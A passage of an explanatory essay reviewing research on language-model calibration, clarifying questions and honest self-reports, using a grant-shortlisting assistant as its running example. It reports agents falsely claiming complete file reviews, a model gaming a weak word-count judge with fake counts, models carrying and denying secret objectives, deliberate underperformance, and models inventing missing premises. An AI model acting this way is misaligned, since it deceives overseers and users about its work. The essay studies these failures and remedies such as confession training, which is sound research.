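An assistant that can't say what is missing from a request might still be able to estimate how likely it is to be right, and a low estimate would be a reason to send a flag. Researchers usually get this estimate by asking the model for a percentage or by reading the probability the model assigned to its answer. To be useful for flagging, the estimate needs two properties, and it can have either one without the other.

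*Calibration* is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. *Discrimination* is how well its confidence separates right inferences from wrong ones. Suppose the charity's assistant makes 100 inferences in a year, gives each one 70%, and gets 70 right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't help the director choose which inferences to check, because it is the same for all of them. Another assistant gives 99% to each of its 70 right inferences and 97% to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its calibration is terrible, since it is wrong every time it gives 97%, but flagging everything below 98% would catch all 30 errors with no false alarms.

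The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, often ten of them, and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, with each band weighted by the number of answers in it. If an assistant gives 60 answers at 90% and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers at 60% and gets 60% of them right, the gaps are 15 points and zero, so

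ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The assistant that always says 70% has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, while the one that says 99% or 97% has an ECE of about 0.28 and an AUROC of 1.

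Some real confidence measures are well calibrated yet barely separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ten ways of measuring models' confidence in their answers to trivia questions. With ordinary instruction-following models, a score computed from the model's hidden states had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.05, but its AUROC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model gave to the words of its answer had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.83. Choosing between the two by calibration would therefore favor the hidden-state score, which is nearly useless for deciding which answers to flag.

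Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Given enough cases with known answers, a developer can learn to read "97%" as "almost certainly wrong" and relabel it. Relabeling leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it does not improve discrimination. The charity needs both, because discrimination determines which inferences the assistant should doubt most, and calibration determines whether a rule such as asking when confidence is below 29/30 means what it appears to mean.

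### Too sure, and too steady

Models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers but got 79% right.

One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the question the same. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the real probability for whatever age the model picks. For guesses within one year, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their estimates averaged 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%.

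People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Their confidence falls as a task gets harder, but not far enough. An assistant that flags everything below a fixed confidence level would therefore flag too little on hard requests and too much on easy ones.

The models were better at ranking their guesses than at putting a number on them. For the five that reason at length before answering, Michael and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the real probability, against 0.48 for the other six. The 0.94 is impressive, but the difficulty of a LifeEval question is obvious from its wording, since one year is clearly a harder target than 20. The difficulty of other requests is less obvious. For example, "pick the 20 most promising" can be harder than "pick the 20 cheapest" without looking it.

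The results were much worse when models had to judge the difficulty for themselves. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had four models recommend items from three catalogs: films, local businesses and toys. For each catalog, the models recommended ten items to each of about 300 people, based on the last 30 things that person had watched, bought or visited. Ravikumar counted a recommendation as a hit if the item was in the catalog, because models often recommend items that aren't. Across the 12 combinations of model and catalog, the hit rate ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%, while average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100. Each model's confidence stayed roughly the same across catalogs, so all four were underconfident about films, where nearly every recommendation was a hit, and overconfident about toys, where only about half were.

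Ravikumar suspects that the models were answering a different question. Asked how confident they were, they seem to have rated how good the recommendation was, not whether the item existed. The charity's assistant could easily do the same. If it reports 85% confidence in its shortlist, the figure may describe how strong the 20 applicants are, when the director needs to know how likely it is that "promising" meant a strong record. (A hit in this study also doesn't mean that the person wanted the item, so even a well-behaved confidence figure would have left the director's question open.)

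A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in. Half the time the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and otherwise as part of the user's message, with nothing else of substance changed. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models' confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared to be their own. For GPT-5.2, the increase was 8 to 22 points.

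Only one of the four options in each question can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For answers that appeared to be the model's own, the total was between about 198% and 315%. For the user's answers, it was between 135% and 243%, which is closer to 100% but still too high.

This suggests a simple remedy, showing the model its own answer as if somebody else had written it. The charity's software could open a new conversation, present the shortlist as a colleague's work and ask how likely it is that the colleague understood the request. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this restored calibration to roughly its level before the models were trained as assistants. But they found no clear difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, so the remedy mostly makes a model less confident in all its answers.

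### Where confidence was informative

Some results are much better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and had each state its confidence along with its answer. AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. If an assistant could separate its correct readings of the director's requests from its incorrect ones that well, it could catch most of its errors with few flags. The test was small, though, with 99 questions and fewer than ten errors per model. Rewording the request for a confidence figure, with the answer held fixed, also moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers.

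Meyer and colleagues also tried the popular alternative of asking the same question several times and treating agreement as a sign of confidence. It did worse, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra attempts, and Claude repeated two of its eight. A misconception that produces a wrong answer once will often produce it again. An assistant that reads "promising" as "has a strong record" could rank the 400 applications four times, get nearly the same 20 names each time, and still not notice the other reading.

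### What training on approval does to confidence

Language models are fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. A model does best at this when the probability it gives each possible word matches how often that word comes next. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models before and after this second stage, using the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice answers. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points, and putting the questions in chat format added nearly three more. ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.137 for the larger of two Qwen3 models and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma 3 model.

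Approval could do this in several ways. Someone rating an answer can tell at once whether it sounds sure but often can't tell whether it is right. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the raters, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding that reward models score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. They also cite work on "preference collapse", in which a model mostly gives the answer people like best and rarely gives alternatives that may be right. For a request like the director's, one of those alternatives could be the intended reading.

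Scoring has a similar effect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, blame marking answers only as right or wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model learns to guess. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

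Hu and colleagues argue that calibration and alignment are separate, so a model can behave as its developers intended and still be overconfident. They say this overconfidence can be about what a user is asking for as well as about facts. They cite a finding that language models are three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, and they interpret it as a sign that the models overestimate how likely they are to have understood the user.

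Further training can undo much of the damage. Some researchers have changed the rewards so that they no longer favor unjustified confidence. Plain training on the task can also work, as Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. Their model had to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, based on that reader's reactions to earlier comments. They trained it on about 57,000 reactions from 3,247 readers and tested it on 783 other readers. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.8%, and ECE fell from 0.200 to 0.006, which is nearly perfect calibration.

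The model's confidence improved less at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Before training, its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong. Afterwards it was 78% and 66%. The gap grew from 3 to 12 percentage points, but the model must still have given many wrong predictions about as much confidence as right ones. The training also needed tens of thousands of cases in which the site had recorded what the reader did.

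### Simulating the user

A single confidence figure also mixes up two kinds of doubt. An assistant may be unsure because it doesn't know the answer, or because it doesn't know what the question means, and only the second kind is a reason to ask the user. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, try to isolate it with a method called INTENT-SIM:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request but doesn't send it.
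2. It plays the part of the user and answers the question ten times.
3. A second model groups together the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The program measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If the spread is large enough, the assistant asks the real user.

The measure of spread is *entropy*. If a share p of the answers falls in each group, then

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

which is 0 when every answer agrees and 1 when the answers split evenly between two groups. One of their examples is translating "There, on the trunk" into French, which has different words for the back of a car and a large storage box. The simulated answers split 60/40, so H is 0.97. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", eight of the ten simulated users meant awards won and two meant nominations, so H is 0.72. The assistant would ask about the trunk first.

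Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM, a method for choosing which requests an assistant should ask about, in six combinations of model and task. If the assistant can ask about 30% of requests, choosing them at random would capture about 30% of the improvement available from asking about everything. INTENT-SIM captured between 15% and 49%, and beat random choice in only three of the six combinations. When the assistant could ask about 10% of requests, INTENT-SIM beat random choice in five. Its AUROC for identifying the requests where a question would help was between 0.50 and 0.63. The models were GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 models, which are now very old, and a current model would surely simulate the user more convincingly.

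A model that is better at playing the director doesn't solve the whole problem, because the same model misread the request. If nine simulated directors out of ten say they want a strong record and one wants to help groups with no other funding, the entropy of their answers, H, is 0.47 bits and the assistant has some reason to ask. If all ten say "strong record", H is zero, even if they are all repeating the misreading. H also depends on which clarifying question the model privately asks. If it asks about the two late applications, H measures only disagreement about late applications.

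### Learning the threshold from past cases

INTENT-SIM gives a score but doesn't determine how high the score must be before the assistant asks. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, sets such a threshold from past cases and comes with a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to build KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask about an instruction.

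Here is how it would work for the charity, with invented numbers. Take nine past requests for which somebody has recorded the right interpretation. For each one, have the assistant list some interpretations and give each a probability, and write down the probability it gave to the right one. Sorted from high to low, these might be

0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.30, 0.08

Suppose the charity wants the assistant to keep the right interpretation at least 80% of the time. Adding one to the number of cases, multiplying by 80% and rounding up if necessary gives 8, so the eighth figure in the list, 0.30, becomes the threshold. When a new request arrives, the assistant keeps every interpretation with a probability of at least 0.30. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps only the first and acts on it. If they are 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07, it keeps the first two and asks which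 one the director meant.

In an example from Ren and colleagues, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter. The language model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.44, the metal one 0.41, and putting either in a bin much less. The threshold set from earlier cases is 0.21, and both bowls exceed it, so the robot asks which one the person means. The system also adds "an option not listed here" to every list of options, so the person can supply the right action if it is missing.

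The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or weak. Ren and colleagues set a target for a kitchen robot of choosing the right plan 85% of the time. The system reached 87% with both of the language models they used, but it asked for help in 67% of cases with the stronger model and 86% with the weaker one. A model that is worse at telling right plans from wrong ones therefore has to ask more questions. Ravikumar found the same limit when using conformal prediction to filter out doubtful recommendations. The filter kept the promised share of real items, but it cut the share of nonexistent ones by 1.65 points at best, because the confidence figures held almost no information about which items were real.

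Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, reduced the number of unnecessary questions by having the model think about the user before it scores the options. Their robot first imagines the outcomes of several movements it could make. The model then lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and judges how well each outcome would serve each one. The probability of an option y is the sum over the possible intentions θ:

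P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) × P(θ)

In their example, a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. Suppose every movement the robot has generated puts the block in the right-hand hole. A model that just picks the best option gives nearly all the probability to that hole. But if it first lists the possible users, it might give 85% to a right-handed user and 15% to a left-handed one. No available movement suits a left-handed user, so that 15% goes to "none of the above". Both options exceed a threshold of 0.10, so the robot asks.

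This partly solves a problem with reserving a fixed 5% for unlisted readings, because here the reserve grows when the model can identify a user whom the options don't serve. Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 labeled cases, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. It balanced keeping the right options with asking few questions better than the alternatives they tried. Asking the model to reason step by step before scoring the options often made the robot ask almost every time. The method still depends on the model identifying left-handed people, which is easy when the request mentions a dominant hand, but the word "promising" gives no such hint.

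### What the guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction works only if the calibration cases and the later ones are drawn at random from the same source. Nine requests about newsletters and travel would be little help in interpreting a request to pick grant winners. The system itself can also change the source. Yuan and colleagues had to recalibrate after the robot learned new movements from its users' corrections. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers the robot's questions accurately.

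Each calibration case also needs a right answer, which somebody has to supply for the charity. If the director labels old jobs by their results, he or she will mark the spring shortlist a success. The method would then count an error in the detection gap as a correct reading by the assistant, and the assistant might ask fewer questions as a result.

Finally, the guarantee is an average over all requests. Suppose 10 requests in 100 contain a word like "promising", which has a natural reading that the director doesn't intend. An assistant that gets all 10 wrong without asking and handles the other 90 correctly has a success rate of 90%, which meets a target of 85% even though all 10 errors could lie in the detection gap.

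### Confidence about what a person wants

Nearly all the evidence on confidence comes from questions with an answer key, such as trivia, exams and life tables. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for more subjective tasks, and Schwager and colleagues point out that calibration research usually assumes a correct answer to score against. Direct tests of confidence about a particular person's preferences are harder to find, but Schwager and colleagues ran one in which the model had to predict real readers' reactions. A simple rule that used only the share of comments each reader had liked so far was right 59.0% of the time, and the model did worse than this rule before training. The larger of their two models was more accurate but had worse calibration.

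Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave GPT-4 a profile of a real person and two chatbot responses, and asked it which response the person had preferred and how certain it was, from 1 to 100. In one dataset, with participants from 75 countries, GPT-4 was right in 108 of the 120 cases (90%) where its certainty was high, with the cutoff at 80, and in 612 of the other 871 (70%). On a set of opinion surveys, it was right 80% of the time when its certainty was high and 60% of the time otherwise. GPT-4's stated certainty was therefore some indication of whether it was right. The older GPT-3.5's was no indication on the surveys, where it was right 57% of the time at either level of certainty.

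However, GPT-4's certainty in the first set helped only a little with flagging errors. Flagging every prediction below the cutoff would have caught 259 of its 271 errors (96%), but it would also have flagged 88% of all predictions, and 70% of the flagged predictions were right. Flagging 88% of predictions at random would have caught about 88% of the errors. Dong and colleagues think the profiles were often to blame, because you can't tell much about what someone likes to drink from knowing they are a doctor. People given the same kind of profile did about as well as GPT-4, so some of this uncertainty can't be removed without asking the person described.

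Both tests are also easier than the director's case in that the model chose between two options (like or dislike in one test, two responses in the other), and one of them was always correct. Low confidence in one option could therefore point to the other. In the director's case, the intended meaning of "promising" may not be among the options.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models act when they have reason to doubt a user's preference, without asking them to state their confidence as a number. In conversations with simulated users, some preferences were well established, while later remarks cast doubt on others, as when someone who had said they like savory food mentioned trying the local bakeries. Human judges of sample replies wanted the assistant to act on an established preference 90% of the time but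 on a doubtful one only 9% of the time. Otherwise they mostly wanted it to ask, check or offer alternatives.

The models' own replies took a suitable approach 83% of the time when the preference was established, but only 37% of the time when it was in doubt. In the doubtful cases, the models usually just acted on the old preference. Yet they picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when Dey and colleagues showed them four possible replies to the same cases, two of which were suitable.

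## Does an assistant that has noticed a doubt report it?

The gap Dey and colleagues found between recognizing a suitable reply and writing one also appears with ambiguous questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses.

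When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, eight of the ten spotted between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models had to answer the same questions, none asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time, and seven did so less than 1% of the time. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
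|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The second column of figures weakens the claim that the models had detected the ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B labeled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its 69.7% almost entirely reflects a tendency to label questions ambiguous whether or not they are. If GPT-4.1 had flagged every question it judged ambiguous, 66% of its flags would have been right, compared with 57.5% for random flagging. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification the most, did so just as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones.

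The set-up also widens the gap, because the prompt for judging invited the models to look for several meanings, while the other prompt told them to answer. All ten models are old, and newer ones ask for clarification more often. Still, most of the ten could tell the two kinds of question apart to some extent, and they conveyed almost none of this to the person asking.

The models asked even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages. Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. A director who gives an assistant ten years of award letters might get fewer questions for the same reason.

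### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that calls a question ambiguous in one conversation may have had no such doubt when it answered the same question in another. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, avoided this problem by examining the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They used a second model to check whether the first had recognized in its reasoning that the question lacked necessary information. They then checked whether the final answer stated that the information was insufficient or that more was needed.

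After ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognized the omission in 77.8% of incomplete questions but told the user in only 63.6%. So at most 82% of its doubts reached the user. The ratio was nearly the same for an open DeepSeek model trained the same way, which recognized the omission in 64.7% and told the user in 52.7%. When a model recognized the omission but didn't tell the user, it wrote that a premise was missing, made one up and answered.

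So out of 100 incomplete questions, Qwen missed the omission in about 22 and noticed it but answered anyway in at least 14. Gu and colleagues trained the model to decide whether a question was answerable before starting to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. They rewarded it partly for sticking to that decision and penalized it for abstaining on a complete question. After this training, the model abstained almost every time it noticed an omission.

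A director who needs 20 names by evening wouldn't want the assistant to stop. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) proposes training a model to choose whether to ask for a missing premise, give an answer conditional on it, or decline to answer. The grant assistant could give a conditional answer by sending two shortlists, one for each meaning of "promising".

### Why a doubt goes unsaid

Su and Cardie attribute the silence to how developers reward models. Training favors responses that people rate as helpful, and someone who asks who played Annie probably prefers a name to a clarifying question. If expressing doubt is rewarded less than answering, the model learns to answer, even when it could have identified the ambiguity if asked. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* also points to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which typically uses fully specified questions and so contains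 no cases where asking is right.

Su and Cardie didn't test their explanation by training models under different rewards, and some evidence suggests that reward isn't the only cause. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied models' internal activity as they answered mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer. The models had an internal signal that something was wrong, but it had little connection to the activity that makes them refuse harmful requests. The connection was already weak after the first stage of training, before developers begin rewarding answers.

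Artificially strengthening or weakening the signal did make the models more or less likely to respond as if the question were invalid, whereas random changes had no such effect. Rewards may therefore have failed to connect recognizing a problem with reporting it, rather than breaking an existing connection. To fix either failure, developers would have to reward the report.

### Reading the doubt from inside the model

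A developer might also try to detect the doubt with a *probe*, without waiting for the model to express it. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labeled examples, that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a request to predict something, such as whether the request is complete.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tried probes on five small models (2 to 14 billion parameters) using 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Like an ambiguous wish, a false assumption can lead to a fluent answer that gives no hint of a problem. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for finding the false assumptions, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Asking a model directly whether the question was sound reached 0.67 at best, while probes reached 0.69 to 0.78.

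That advantage is real but moderate. Wagner's probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on an easier set of unanswerable questions, but a classifier that used only the questions' wording scored 0.87, which means that much of the probes' apparent success came from vocabulary. On the Reddit questions, a wording-only classifier scored 0.59.

Wagner then tested whether a probe could help a model challenge false assumptions without also challenging sound questions. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. When instructed to point them out, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions, and in one case denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. When Wagner used the probe to select which questions got this instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions.

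About a quarter of the questions in the original collection rest on a false assumption. At that rate, 30% of the model's challenges would be justified with the instruction alone and 50% with the probe, but with the probe the model misses more than half of the false assumptions. Like the instruction alone, a request such as "tell me if anything is unclear" could give the director many more flags without making the assistant much better at choosing what to flag.

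In other cases the model's output already contains the information, and only the threshold needs to change. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about whether something was valid. One model always said yes, but it preferred "yes" by a larger margin for valid items than for invalid ones, and this margin ranked them with an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a larger margin before counting the answer as a yes raised the model's score to 81% without a probe. Developers therefore need to find where the information gets lost before choosing a remedy.

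Asking an assistant about a claim is sometimes enough to make it report a doubt. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that a small model, Minerva-7B, could correct a falsehood when asked about it but accepted the same falsehood when a question merely assumed it. The study concludes that such a model is "protected only when someone asks", which is little help to a director who has no reason to ask.

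### Using a probe to decide when to ask

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could detect when an assistant should ask a question. They built 423 conversations in which a simulated user revealed the requirements of a task one at a time. At each turn, they knew whether the user had said enough for the assistant to do the task.

Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information worked well on another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. But probes trained on single questions mostly failed in conversations. They typically indicated one or two turns too early that the user had given enough information, so the assistant would have stopped asking while something was still missing. Probes trained on conversations did much better, at about 0.93, but a simple classifier that counted the words in the user's messages reached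 0.91.

The researchers then had the conversation-trained probe trigger a clarifying question whenever it indicated that information was missing. In four models, 74% to 88% of these questions came at a turn when information really was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random times. The probe caught 68% to 90% of the turns with missing information. Although the probe flagged missing information well, the models didn't reliably complete more tasks with it than without it, and a simple prompt that restated all the user's messages before the final answer often worked better.

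Better detection would have added little. Even when the researchers used the true labels to decide when to ask, success was at most 8 percentage points higher than with the probe. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to how the models used the answers to their questions. They also found that answering too early did little harm, because the model could revise its answer as the user revealed more. The grant director reveals nothing more after receiving the shortlist, so a well-timed question would probably help the charity more than it helped the users in these conversations.

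But the charity would first need a probe that works on its requests. Training one takes access to the model's internals and labeled examples of requests the assistant has misread, and the director doesn't know which requests those are. There is also no reason to expect a probe for missing numbers in mathematics problems to react to the word "promising".

### What agents leave out of their reports

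Assistants do not reliably admit doubts in their final messages, even when the relevant facts are in their own records. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the models to process, but in 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened or saw none of its contents.

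The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. In 52.8% it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-sol did so in 3 of 59. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that looked at every file.

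Smyth and colleagues do not claim that the agents meant to deceive anyone. But the omission was in the log of each agent's actions, so an agent could have reported it without understanding what the user wanted. The grant assistant would need to report that it had chosen one meaning of a word over another, which is much harder to find.

Giving a model a separate form to fill in may not be enough to make it report its doubts. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a self-report that a model wrote together with its answer, and the report mirrored the answer. The researchers prompted the model to write the report but did not train it to write an honest one.

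### A reward for owning up

OpenAI has tried adding that training, as Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. After the model answers, it is prompted for a "confession", a report on how well the answer met the request. Another language model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

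The first part of the confession lists what a good answer should have done and assesses whether the answer did it. The second part lists uncertainties and conflicts, including ambiguities and judgment calls. The grant assistant could flag its doubt there by writing, "I took 'promising' to mean a strong record and was not sure the director meant that."

Of course, a model could learn to fool the judge of its confessions just as it can learn to fool the judge of its answers. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because admitting a fault is easier than hiding it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests then earns more. But once the model has done it, explaining the trick is easy, and so is checking the explanation. If the judge accepts a true admission with probability v and a false denial with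 probability t, admitting pays whenever

v > t

A judge is good enough even if it would believe a false denial half the time, as long as it accepts a true admission more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this by having a model write text with a set number of words in each sentence, scored by a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the real count was. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these got steadily more accurate, and nearly all were right by the end. Once the model confessed that a sentence didn't have 12 words, the judge could easily confirm it.

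In a later comparison on tasks unlike those in training, confession training made models more likely to say outright that their bad behavior had broken a requirement, when previously they might have said they were unsure whether it had happened. The training made little difference when there was nothing to confess. On one test, where the model had a motive to score badly on purpose, the trained model appeared to confess less reliably. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

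### When there is nothing to own up to

The argument for confessions is strongest when the model knowingly did something wrong, such as tricking a test, because it can then show how it did so. Barak and colleagues report that confessions fail more often when the model broke a requirement out of genuine confusion. An assistant that has misread its principal is confused in this way. It would probably list "pick the 20 most promising applicants" as a requirement, check the shortlist against its own reading of "promising", and report that it had complied.

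Confessions are also limited by their fixed form. Barak and colleagues compare them with monitoring a model's written reasoning, which can reveal problems nobody anticipated. A model might respond honestly to the questions on the form, they write, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". The form's section on uncertainties is broad enough to include almost anything, but the assistant still has to think of "promising" as an uncertainty.

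Training a model to admit mistakes can generalize surprisingly far when the model does have something to hide. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used 385 school-level questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They trained GPT-4.1 to give both answers, and to reply honestly when the next message asked whether the answer was true. They included the wrong answers deliberately, so that the model would learn to admit its own mistakes.

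They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective and instructions not to reveal it. For example, it had to book visitors' travel only on American Airlines, even though this cost far more. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The trained model's answers almost perfectly separated the runs that had a secret objective from those that didn't, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. It revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. It could still carry out the secret objective just as well as before.

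But a secret objective is written in the model's instructions, so the model only has to repeat it. Li and colleagues note that their method reveals what the model was told to do, whether or not the model did it. Nobody told the grant assistant to ignore need, so if the director asked whether it had a hidden objective, an honest assistant would say no.

### More honest, or just more thorough?

A model whose confessions improve with training may not have become more honest. If it already fills in the form truthfully during training, rewarding honesty can't make it more honest, and any improvement must have another cause. The model may have learned to check its work more carefully, write longer reports, or say yes more readily when asked about a fault. Barak and colleagues observed more definite admissions and fewer expressions of uncertainty, which these causes could explain as well as greater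 honesty could.

Honesty may not need a separate channel. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work at Anthropic in which making a model more honest in ordinary chat also improved its reports about itself. The paper's own method does use a separate channel. It trains a small add-on to report honestly and switches it off while the model does its main work, so the training can't change how the model does that work.

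Whether the gain comes from honesty or thoroughness matters less for the charity. Its grant assistant isn't hiding anything, so searching more carefully for judgment calls would help it more than a stronger commitment to the truth. Making it readier to admit faults would be less useful, because it might confess to things it hasn't done, and the director would then have to sort the real flags from the invented ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%.

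### Checking a report that all is well

The most serious objection to rewarding honest reports is that a report admitting no problems is hard to verify. A judge can check "this sentence has 14 words, not 12" by counting, but to check "there were no problems" it has to look for problems itself, which is as hard as checking the original work. If people can't see an error and the judge looks for the same signs of trouble that they do, a false report of no problems will usually pass.

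In that case the condition v > t can fail. Suppose the judge accepts a false "no uncertainties" 99% of the time, because the shortlist looks excellent, but accepts a true admission about "promising" only 90% of the time, because it sometimes dismisses the admission as a quibble. The assistant then gets more reward for keeping quiet, and the training meant to produce honest reports teaches it to leave out a doubt it had. It could also satisfy the judge by admitting something minor, such as its hesitation over the two late applications.

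An assistant can leave a doubt unreported without plotting against anyone. A model that has learned from human writing what people say about good-looking work may write "this looks fine" because a person would.

But the objection is weaker for ambiguity than for hidden tampering. A judge can see that "promising" has two plausible meanings without knowing which one the director intended. Once the assistant has named both, the judge can confirm the ambiguity from the request alone, so v should be high. It is harder to make the judge notice an ambiguity that the assistant has left out. Developers could give the judge more computing time than the assistant, or penalize omissions heavily. They could also plant ambiguities in the training tasks, as the makers of the benchmarks do, and tell the judge about them. If this cut the judge's acceptance of false all-clears from 99% to 60%, admitting a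 doubt would again earn the assistant more reward than staying silent.

Relying on planted ambiguities would limit how much training developers can do. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in a judge that needs no correct answers, because developers can then add confessions to any training task. But without those answers, the judge is most likely to miss the same errors that people miss. It might work to combine the two, using planted cases to teach the assistant to report doubts and ordinary tasks to extend that habit more widely. We don't yet know whether an assistant trained this way would also report ambiguities that its trainers never thought of.

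### How much of the gap honest reporting can reach

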